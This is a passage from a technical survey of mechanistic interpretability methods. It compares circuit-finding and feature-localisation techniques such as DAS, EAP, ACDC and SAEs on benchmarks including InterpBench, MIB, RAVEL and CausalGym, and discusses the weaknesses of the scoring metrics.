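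An intermediate IIA, such as the 0.70 for the midpoint in Alpaca, is hard to interpret. The algorithm might be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these apart:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
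3. Draw a graph with a link between two inputs if swapping the variable matches the algorithm in both directions. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The first test used GPT-2 Small, which had been trained to compute (p AND q) OR r for three true-or-false statements about the prompt. Aligning the final answer with a location in layer 7 gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs revealed two groups, one in which "p AND q" was false and one in which it was true. When "p AND q" is false, the answer is r, so the location probably held r and not the full answer.

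The size of the score supports this. Each statement was true half of the time, so a location that held only r would pass on the half of the pairs where r is true in the source. It would also pass on the remaining pairs when "p AND q" has the same truth value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 81%, close to the observed figure.

Li and colleagues then added "p AND q" to the algorithm as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q. They recovered the whole structure starting from the answer alone. The procedure also ruled out (p OR r) AND (q OR r), a different algorithm that gives the same answer on every input.

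In a second test, Gemma-2-2B answered questions about a list of ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". The proposed variable was the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The account worked when the statement was among the first three or came last, and mostly failed in between. This confirmed a pattern earlier researchers had found by hand. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features could pick out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

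Sorting can also make a poor alignment look better than it is. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%, and they conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few major languages. But after a swap between two English-speaking cities, the correct answer is still "English", and the model would give it even if the subspace held no information about language. High scores within a group are informative only if the variable takes different values there, as r did in the first test.

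### How Llama counts months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the model might count around the circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to find where the calculation happens. At the last token, they could swap the starting month with an IIA of nearly 100% just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after this block, the IIA fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace for the answer appeared. They found the same pattern for days of the week, hours and ordinary addition.

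These scores fit both algorithms, because swapping in the answer "February" gives the same result whether the model stores it as 2 or as 14. To tell them apart, the researchers patched the answer's subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, where 2 and 14 are different answers. The model output the full sum, 14, or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both mean March. Patching in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a month question, made the model answer "February". On month questions, such patches worked about as often as the model answers correctly without patching.

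The model therefore seems to use ordinary addition for months, even though it also represents them in a circle. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP block. All four tasks share these neurons. Patching also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. When they patched from month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the model still gave the correct sum on the addition prompt in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

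## Which methods find the right circuit?

Researchers need known circuits to grade circuit-finding methods, because circuits that people worked out by hand are an unreliable standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) patched the components of GPT-2 Small on 10,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. Patching some heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the answer more often than patching some heads inside it. Patching the first MLP block changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the circuit omits this block because the original study looked only at heads. A method graded against this circuit would therefore be penalized for correctly including the block.

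### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language in which each operation can be performed by an attention head or an MLP block.

Tracr calculates a transformer's weights from a program instead of training them, so we know which components do what. For example, a program might report, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. On "x a x c" it should output 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. An MLP block can do this because it needs only the token itself. The program then averages the marks over the current and earlier positions, which an attention head does by attending to all of them equally.

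Compiled transformers have the drawback of being very different from trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition, since every variable has its own direction. A method could do well on such a network just by keeping whatever isn't zero, which wouldn't help with GPT-2.

### Training a network to hold a chosen circuit

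InterpBench keeps Tracr's programs but replaces the compiled weights with trained ones. For each step of a program, the researchers choose a head or MLP block in a new network to carry it out. They also add spare heads with no role. Training then draws pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and applies three penalties:

1. Run the network normally on the base input, and penalise a wrong answer.
2. Patch a component that has a role with its activation from the source input, make the matching swap in the program, and penalise any difference between the two outputs.
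3. Patch a component that has no role with its activation from the source input, and penalise any output except the right answer for the base input.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues added the third, which they call strictness, because the earlier method never tests the spare components. Suppose the program stores its input x as V and outputs V, and the network computes

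y = a + b − c

where a, b and c are all copies of x and a has the role of V. Patching a works perfectly, since b and c cancel and y equals the new value of a. The network therefore passes the first two tests. But if x = 1 and b takes its value from x = 0, y falls to 0. The spare component b affects the output, and the strictness penalty would train this effect away.

The penalty seems to work. In the 16 main models, patching a spare component from another input usually never changed the output, and in the worst case it did so 9% of the time. In networks trained without the penalty, spare components often had large effects. However, the penalty patches only one spare component at a time, so it could miss those that matter only in combination, a limitation Kadu and colleagues found for single patches in general.

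Zero ablation gave a less reassuring result. In one of the 16 models, at least half of the spare components changed the output at least 75% of the time when set to zero. This is probably because a spare component can pass the strictness test by writing the same vector on every input, and the rest of the network can come to depend on that vector. The output of most spare components with large effects did vary very little, although a few didn't fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable. The answer key is therefore correct for one kind of question, namely which components carry information about the input that the output depends on.

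### Five methods on 16 small networks

InterpBench now has 86 networks, of which 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main Tracr-based networks to compare five methods: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and subnetwork probing on nodes and on edges.

Each method was scored by its AUROC over edges, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. If a method ranks five edges in the order true, false, true, false, false, there are six ways to pair a true edge with a false one. The true edge ranks higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

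ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. The two methods performed about equally in Conmy and colleagues' earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. This is a good argument for testing methods on known circuits, since the earlier comparison didn't show which method was better.

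ACDC also beat EAP and subnetwork probing on edges, but its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of EAP-IG. Sixteen networks may be too few to reveal a difference, so this result doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. EAP-IG was also indistinguishable from subnetwork probing on edges, so the same reasoning would make it equal to both that method and ACDC, even though ACDC scored higher.

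Plain EAP performed poorly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained every network until it passed all the intervention tests on held-out data. Flat regions like the one in y = min(1, 2a) cause larger errors in EAP than in EAP-IG, which would explain why EAP-IG did well on the same networks. EAP's poor result may therefore come from this training and may not apply to ordinary networks.

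This complicates their view of the benchmark as a minimum standard. They say a method that can't find circuits in these tiny, single-task networks won't give faithful results in large language models. But a method might fail here because of a quirk that large models lack, and EAP has done rather well on trained language models.

### How MIB scores a circuit

The evidence on trained models comes mainly from the circuit track of MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on 12 combinations of model and task. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks were IOI, addition, subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, and two sets of school science questions.

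No one knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. The tester keeps the circuit C intact and gives everything outside it the activation from a counterfactual prompt. With m for the resulting logit difference, N for the full model and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which every component is patched,

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the empty circuit has one of −1. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 has a faithfulness of 3/4. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out the heads that work against the right answer. Its logit difference might then be 5, which gives a faithfulness of 6/4, or 1.5.

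Whether 1.5 is better or worse than 1 depends on what the researcher wants, so Mueller and colleagues use two summary scores. Both build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size k:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and parts of the curve above 1 raise the score further. CPR suits a search for the components that promote a behaviour. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so zero is best and rising above 1 counts as an error. It suits a search for everything that affects the behaviour, including components that work against it. The testers therefore keep the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

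When edges are ranked at random, the circuit typically recovers nothing until it contains half of them, and faithfulness then climbs to 1 as the rest are added. The region under such a curve is a triangle with area ½ · ½ · 1 = 0.25, which leaves an area of 0.75 between the curve and 1. In GPT-2 Small, random rankings scored exactly these values.

The example also shows a weakness of these scores, which is that they give little weight to small circuits. Half of each score comes from circuits that contain over half of the model, and less than 1% comes from circuits with up to 1% of the edges. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges, then matched the full model perfectly from 2% onward, its CMD would be about 0.014, which is close to the best scores achieved so far. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC kept for completing dates. A method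 can therefore have a nearly perfect CMD even if it fails at every circuit size that a person could realistically interpret.

### One known circuit beside the trained models

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network by Gupta and colleagues' method to perform IOI by a simplified circuit. It has six layers with four heads each. Here they could measure AUROC directly. The table sets these scores beside the CMD for IOI in two trained models. All the methods that need replacement activations take them from counterfactual prompts:

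| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| exact patching of edges | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| uniform gradient sampling (a learned mask) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
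| information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The most surprising score is the 0.28 for exact patching, because EAP scored 0.73 and only estimates what exact patching measures. The 0.28 is also far below chance, and reversing the ranking would have given 0.72.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of changing many edges together. Redundant edges, like those from a and b in the toy network, would then rank below any irrelevant edge with a small accidental effect, and several redundant edges could push a ranking below chance.

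Neither reason seems sufficient. Using fewer examples adds noise, which should pull the score towards 0.5 and not past it. EAP also scores edges one at a time. The training method makes the result stranger still, because it penalised the network whenever patching a component outside the circuit changed the answer, which should make true edges easy for exact patching to recognise. (Those outside components could still shift the logit difference without changing the answer.)

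This number is weak evidence about exact patching because it comes from one small network, on which even the random ranking's score was 0.06 away from 0.5. ACDC, which also uses exact patches but keeps earlier removals in place, was among the best methods on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks.

The results on trained models are mixed too. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, exact patching had the best CMD, 0.02, and the best CPR, 2.30. In Qwen-2.5, EAP did better than exact patching on both tasks, with a CMD of 0.15 against 0.49 on IOI and 0.07 against 0.36 on multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues didn't run exact patching on the two larger models because they excluded any method that took more than a week.

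On average, EAP-IG on inputs did best on both CMD and CPR. Its lead is small, and plain EAP matched or beat it on several tasks in Llama. On the harder science questions, EAP had a CMD of 0.18 and EAP-IG on inputs had 0.22 (lower is better). Where the mask method fitted into memory, it did slightly worse than EAP-IG on inputs, even though it considers many edges at once.

The two kinds of evidence conflict most clearly for information flow routes. The method's AUROC of 0.71 equals that of EAP-IG on inputs. But on IOI in trained models, its CMD was close to random in Qwen-2.5 and worse than random in Llama (0.83, against 0.74 for random). It did much better on arithmetic in Llama, with a CMD of 0.22. A method that ranks the edges of a small artificial circuit fairly well can apparently still build poor circuits in a language model.

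Attribution patching of neurons may score low partly because of how MIB measures circuit size. MIB counts edges, so including a whole node counts as including all the edges that leave it. Including a neuron counts as including a proportional share of those edges, whether or not the circuit needs them. Mueller and colleagues think circuits built from nodes or neurons do badly because they can't be as sparse as circuits built from edges.

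### The choice of replacement activations

EAP can estimate the effect of counterfactual, mean or optimal ablation, depending on which activation it uses as the replacement. This choice mattered as much as the choice of method:

| Replacement used by EAP | Known circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 Small, IOI, CMD | Qwen-2.5, IOI, CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
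| mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

On the trained models, counterfactual replacements did better than the alternatives in every comparison in the table, sometimes by a wide margin. Mueller and colleagues expected this for two reasons, which are hard to separate. Counterfactual prompts isolate the distinction the task is about, so they may be better for finding the circuit. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual replacements to compute faithfulness, which favours methods that search with them.

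The known circuit allows a partial check, because AUROC compares edges with an answer key and involves no ablation. Mean and optimal replacements scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones on this measure, reversing the earlier order. A gap of 0.05 on one small network is too small to show that they are better, but it suggests that some of the advantage of counterfactual replacements on trained models comes from matching the ablation used in the test.

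### Newer entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB in 2025, summarised in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, mostly improvements on methods already tested in MIB.

One team averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a mask method. Averaging all four sets of scores, including those from edge pruning, gave a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5. On the private test data, Mueller and colleagues had recorded 1.89 and 1.73 in the same two models for EAP-IG on inputs, and 2.39 and 1.20 for exact patching. The combination therefore did well in both models, while exact patching did well only in GPT-2 Small.

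A second team worked on how to turn scores into circuits. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, so the team recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also fixed the share of helpful edges in the circuit and used an optimiser to choose the edges together instead of adding them greedily. The resulting circuits had a CMD of 0.02 or below on IOI in GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 and Llama, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, where EAP's CMD was 0.12.

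The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 Small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. Exact patching also succeeded in GPT-2 Small and failed in Qwen-2.5, so a result on GPT-2 Small alone seems a poor guide to how a method will do elsewhere. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, and none of the new entries has a score on the known circuit.

A much larger improvement came in September 2026, when *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average score of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns one score for each component. At every training step it picks a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k components with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their counterfactual activations. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference.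 Because k changes at every step, a single run produces a ranking that gives a circuit of any size.

The leaderboard score is an average CPR, so 5.6 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, produced 5.6 times the full model's effect. It is hard to call such a circuit an account of how the model answers. The method maximised the logit difference that CPR is based on, and CPR has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and also that CPR gives little weight to small circuits. They propose another measure, compactness, which measures only how often a circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small sizes. On compactness, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

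*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) rescored the released Matryoshka circuits in October. Across the 12 combinations in MIB, the circuits' values of 1 − CMD summed to 1.0, an average CMD of about 0.92. Random rankings of edges have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A few extreme overshoots could dominate the sum, and the Matryoshka method was not designed to achieve a low CMD. Still, the method does worse than random rankings on this score while leading on the benchmark's other score.

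Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, JuntaLearner, had a total CMD of 9.1, or an average of 0.24. It draws sets of components, patches each set with counterfactual activations, and learns which sets do the most damage when patched. The sets start large, so that a main head and its backup can be patched together, and shrink during training.

They also ran a comparison outside MIB, using only attention heads, on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is the part they patch. Both scores stop at 1, so overshooting earns nothing, and small circuits count for more than in MIB:

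| Method | Behaviour kept by the circuit alone | Behaviour lost without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| exact patching, signed scores | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| EAP, signed scores | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| exact patching, absolute scores | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG, signed scores | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| EAP-IG, absolute scores | 0.44 | 0.44 |
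| EAP, absolute scores | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Exact patching is among the best methods here, although it had looked unreliable on edges. JuntaLearner scored slightly higher, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the researchers chose its settings by their scores on these same tasks. EAP-IG, the best method in MIB, did worse than plain EAP when both used signed scores. The rule for turning scores into a circuit also made a large difference. Ranking heads by signed scores instead of absolute ones raised EAP's score for lost behaviour from 0.39 to 0.56. That gain of 0.17 was twice the remaining gap between EAP and exact patching.

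Models also have far fewer heads than edges, which makes exact patching practical. In Llama-3.1-8B, exact patching took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for JuntaLearner. On the two smaller models, exact patching was faster.

A circuit can do well on both columns by including components that the model needs for every task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore patched each circuit while the model performed the other tasks, and subtracted the average damage on those tasks from the damage on the intended one. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG with signed scores matched the strongest methods for lost behaviour on four of the five tasks before the subtraction, but its score was negative on three tasks afterwards. It tended to rank the same heads highest whatever the task.

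### A yardstick made of interventions

These comparisons are partly circular. MIB scores a circuit in a trained model by patching everything outside it, and some of the competing methods directly optimise the result of that patching. Their scores may reflect how well they do on this test rather than whether they find the mechanism.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison of the Matryoshka method and JuntaLearner suggests that a researcher who uses only one test will largely determine the winner by the choice of test. The Matryoshka method trains by patching everything outside the circuit, which is how testers measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself. Over the 15 combinations of model and task, the Matryoshka method had the higher faithfulness in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuit did more damage in 12, so each method did best on the intervention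 it had trained on.

MIB keeps a proposed set of components and replaces the rest, which is a natural way to test the claim that those components produce a behaviour. But the test only supports a claim that they are sufficient under one kind of replacement. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size to test whether the wrong one can have a higher faithfulness score.

The objection also applies in part to the known circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained them into the networks with interchange interventions, and penalised any effect of patching the other components. A component therefore counts as part of the true circuit because patching it affects the output. This favours methods that measure or estimate the effects of patches over methods based on something else, such as the size of the vectors a component writes. Some of the spare components mattered under zero ablation, so a circuit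 defined by that intervention would have included them.

Two facts weaken the objection. Gupta and colleagues fixed each circuit before any method searched for it, and intervention-based methods didn't automatically score highest. Exact patching came last on MIB's known circuit, while information flow routes, which involve no intervention, scored 0.71. Tracr's compiled networks avoid the objection because the compiler writes the weights without any patching, but they are too unlike trained networks for success on them to mean much.

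Both benchmarks also score only a circuit's location. *InterpBench* supplies the program that each network runs, but its comparison checks the list of edges, not whether anyone could work out the program from them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) makes the same point about existing circuit benchmarks, and builds on InterpBench to test explanations of what a circuit's components do.

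These results also don't settle whether causal methods beat input saliency, because none of the tables includes a method that scores words or pixels. AUROC over edges can't be used for that comparison, since saliency maps rank parts of the prompt rather than parts of the network. The tables do include attribution formulas applied to internal components. One of these is EAP-IG, which adapts integrated gradients to score edges, using a matched counterfactual prompt as the baseline. Integrated gradients did poorly in Lee and colleagues' trigger-word test, but EAP-IG had the best average scores in MIB's original comparison.

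## Which methods isolate a variable the network computes with?

Finding the right circuit doesn't show what its activations represent, because a single hidden vector usually encodes many things at once. For a prompt about Paris, the vector at the city's name may encode its continent, country and language. To isolate the continent, a researcher looks for features of the vector that encode the continent and nothing else. The researcher then tests them with an interchange intervention, which replaces only those features' values with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

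The features can be individual entries of the vector, which benchmarks usually call neurons. They can also be principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, or directions that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns by training on the swaps.

### Separating the attributes of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, each with six attributes, and 150 prompt templates for querying them. A feature's final score is the average of "Cause", the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value, and "Iso", the share that leave the other attributes unchanged.

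They tested each method on Llama2-7B at the last token of the entity's name, using whichever layer gave the best result:

| Features | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| neurons, chosen by a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
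| multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap with no effect would score about 50%. It would leave the target unchanged (a Cause of 0) and the other attributes undisturbed (an Iso of 1). Principal components and SAE features scored below that 50%.

Ordinary DAS trains a feature only to change the target attribute. When it learned a feature for a city's continent, swapping that feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for changing other attributes and removed most of these side effects. None of the five supervised methods, including multi-task DAS, could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The model may not have separate variables for these pairs.

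The ranking of SAE features is harder to interpret because the methods also selected features differently. For SAEs and principal components, the researchers kept the features that a classifier used to predict the attribute, but a feature can predict an attribute without affecting the output. DAS and the neuron masks were instead trained directly on interventions.

### One direction for a grammatical feature

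*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares methods on 29 grammatical tasks in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method looks for a single direction in the residual stream that encodes the difference between the two sentences. The researchers then replace the vector's value along that direction with the value from the other sentence and measure how far the odds shift towards the other word.

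Suppose "is" starts out nine times as likely as "are", and the swap makes "are" nine times as likely as "is". The odds have changed by a factor of 81, so the score is the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. Arora and colleagues take the score at the best token position in each layer and average these scores across layers.

A large effect might show only that a method is flexible enough to force an output. To check, they repeated the tests with arbitrary words as the answers. On a task that calls for "he" or "she", the control uses "dog" and "give" instead. Subtracting the control's effect from the original effect gives a score called selectivity. The results for the largest model were:

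| Direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| difference between the two groups' average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| first principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect in every model, but the probe was more selective in all six models with at least 160 million parameters.

Selectivity is a harsh correction for DAS, the only one of these methods that trains on the output words. Replacing "she" with "give" changes DAS's target but not the probe's direction. The control therefore shows what DAS could have learned, not necessarily what it learned on the original task. A direction that shifts the model from "is" to "are" may still be the one the model uses, but the control shows that a large effect is weak evidence of this when the method was trained to produce that effect. DAS even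 found effects in a newly initialised Pythia model, which had not learned any grammar.

### MIB's causal variable track

The largest comparison is the second track of MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues tested five types of features on variables from several tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct, while the source question labels them K, P, Q and M, and the second is correct. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should produce "B", the base question's second label, while replacing the answer letter should produce "P".

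The other variables are the carry in two-digit addition; a city's country, continent and language in RAVEL; and the two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads of the IOI circuit. In this track, the researchers selected principal components, SAE features and neurons with the same kind of mask, trained on interchange interventions. This removes the difference in selection that complicates RAVEL's original results.

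The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is the mean squared error in predicting GPT-2 Small's logit difference, so lower is better:

| Features | Position of the answer | Answer letter | Carry | Continent | IOI position signal (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 2.45 |
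| principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 2.24 |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | not tested |
| neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 2.22 |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 2.20 |

DAS had the best average in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, task and variable. The exception was the carry variable in Gemma-2 2B, where every method did poorly.

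The percentages have different baselines. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), a random subspace in Llama averages 33% for the position, 16% for the answer letter and 26% for the carry. A swap with no effect would also score 33% for the position, because only the letters change in a third of the pairs. For the continent, half of the prompts ask about another attribute, so a swap with no effect would score at least about 50%. DAS's 75% is therefore roughly halfway between that baseline and a perfect score.

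Best-layer scores can hide large differences between methods. At the last token of the last layer, the vector determines the next word, so swapping the full vector must change the answer. This swap scores 100% for the answer letter without isolating it. In other layers, the last token's vector also holds the answer's position, and a full swap moves both the letter and the position. DAS can separate the two in nearly every layer, so it leads by 17 points on the average score even though the best-layer scores are tied.

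Averages across layers, by contrast, can understate how well a method works, because they include layers where the network may not yet have computed the variable at the tokens tested, and a faithful method should fail there. The gap between 77% and 91% for the position may therefore reflect when the model finds the answer more than any weakness of DAS.

Two of the tasks provide only weak evidence that anyone found the variable. Llama may not compute a carry, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that what looks like one is partly the tens digit of the answer. On IOI, their formula predicts that reversing the name signal should change the logit difference by about 1.5. DAS's mean squared error for that signal was 2.08, so its typical error was about 1.4, nearly as large as the predicted effect. Some of this error may come from the formula, which gives the same prediction for every sentence.

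### SAE features and neurons

SAE features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 combinations where the researchers tested both. SAE features had the better best-layer score in only three, each time by one point. "Neurons" here means entries of the residual stream, not the MLP activations that recent work on neuron circuits uses.

Part of the reason may be that an SAE's features don't reproduce the activation exactly. The benchmark keeps the remaining error at its value on the base prompt, so swapping features can't transfer any information in that error. Swapping all the neurons does transfer it, because that swaps the full vector. The effect seems visible in Gemma, where SAE features reached at most 90% for the answer letter on multiple-choice questions, while a full swap reaches 100%.

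The weak results for principal components may depend more on the set-up. The multiple-choice task has only about 100 training examples, which Mueller and colleagues suspect is too few to estimate good components. When Chang and colleagues ran the task on Gemma with their own settings, masks on principal components scored about ten points higher than masks on SAE features.

### Non-linear versions of DAS

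Only one team entered the variable track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, with two modifications of DAS. One mixes the features through a small neural network during training. The simpler one applies only tanh, which squashes large values towards 1 or −1. Arad and colleagues report gains over ordinary DAS on both RAVEL and multiple-choice questions, with the largest on RAVEL. In Llama, the simpler version raised the average from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. For the carry, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

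The more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one on RAVEL. In Llama, it also raised the average for the answer's position from 77% to 81%.

Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) illustrates this concern with a small network that compares pairs of objects. Linear maps fitted the proposed algorithm better in some layers than in others, but non-linear maps removed this difference. The higher RAVEL scores therefore need controls like CausalGym's before they count as evidence of better localisation.

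### What the supervision is worth

DAS has an advantage in these comparisons because it trains its directions to maximise the quantity that MIB measures. SAE features and principal components are fixed before anyone defines the variable, and supervision affects only which of them the mask selects. Mueller and colleagues therefore call DAS a "skyline" for unsupervised methods to aim at. Its lead over SAEs shows that supervision helps, which isn't surprising. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative, because both get the same supervision.

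Muratore and Mathis measured how much of DAS's supervision is necessary. DAS normally needs hand-designed prompt pairs and an algorithm that supplies the correct output for every swap. Their method, PSI, needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce. For the position of a multiple-choice answer, the list is the question's four letters, and the rule is to take the position from the source. PSI then pairs prompts at random and trains a subspace to transfer the model's own probabilities over the four positions.

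PSI matched or beat the published DAS scores on most of the multiple-choice tasks, but part of its lead came from more data and more training steps. When both were matched, the two methods did equally well. On RAVEL, PSI did worse than DAS for every model and variable tested. PSI also still needs a hypothesis, because someone has to name the variable. For the carry, the list contains the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so writing the list requires knowing how to add.

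Designing the pairs mattered little when there were enough prompts. In one layer of Gemma, full supervision gave an IIA of 91.4%, while random pairs from all 383 usable prompts gave 90.8%. Random pairs did clearly worse, at 84.2%, when drawn from only 108 prompts.

Training on correct answers can make a method less faithful to what the model computes. Muratore and Mathis tested this on school science questions, of which Gemma answered about 80% correctly. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly, so a faithful swap should transfer the wrong answer. PSI's subspace transferred the wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Yet the second subspace scored slightly higher on MIB's measure, 71.5% against 70.0%. MIB discards prompts that the model gets wrong, so it can't detect this failure.

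There is also evidence that supervised methods find a variable the model uses. With both DAS and PSI, swapping a subspace trained on capital-letter labels still moved the answer's position in every test pair when both questions used lowercase labels. But when the base question used digits, the swap worked less than half the time, even though the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. The model apparently doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the labels are digits.

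### The case for unsupervised features

Unsupervised features don't require anyone to guess the variable in advance. If a network adds without using a carry, a DAS search for the carry can fail or find something correlated with it, but it won't reveal what the network does instead. An SAE produces thousands of features, some of which may correspond to variables nobody thought to test. RAVEL, CausalGym and MIB don't measure such discoveries because they test only variables that people chose beforehand. The same SAE can also be used for many tasks, while DAS needs new training for each variable and location.

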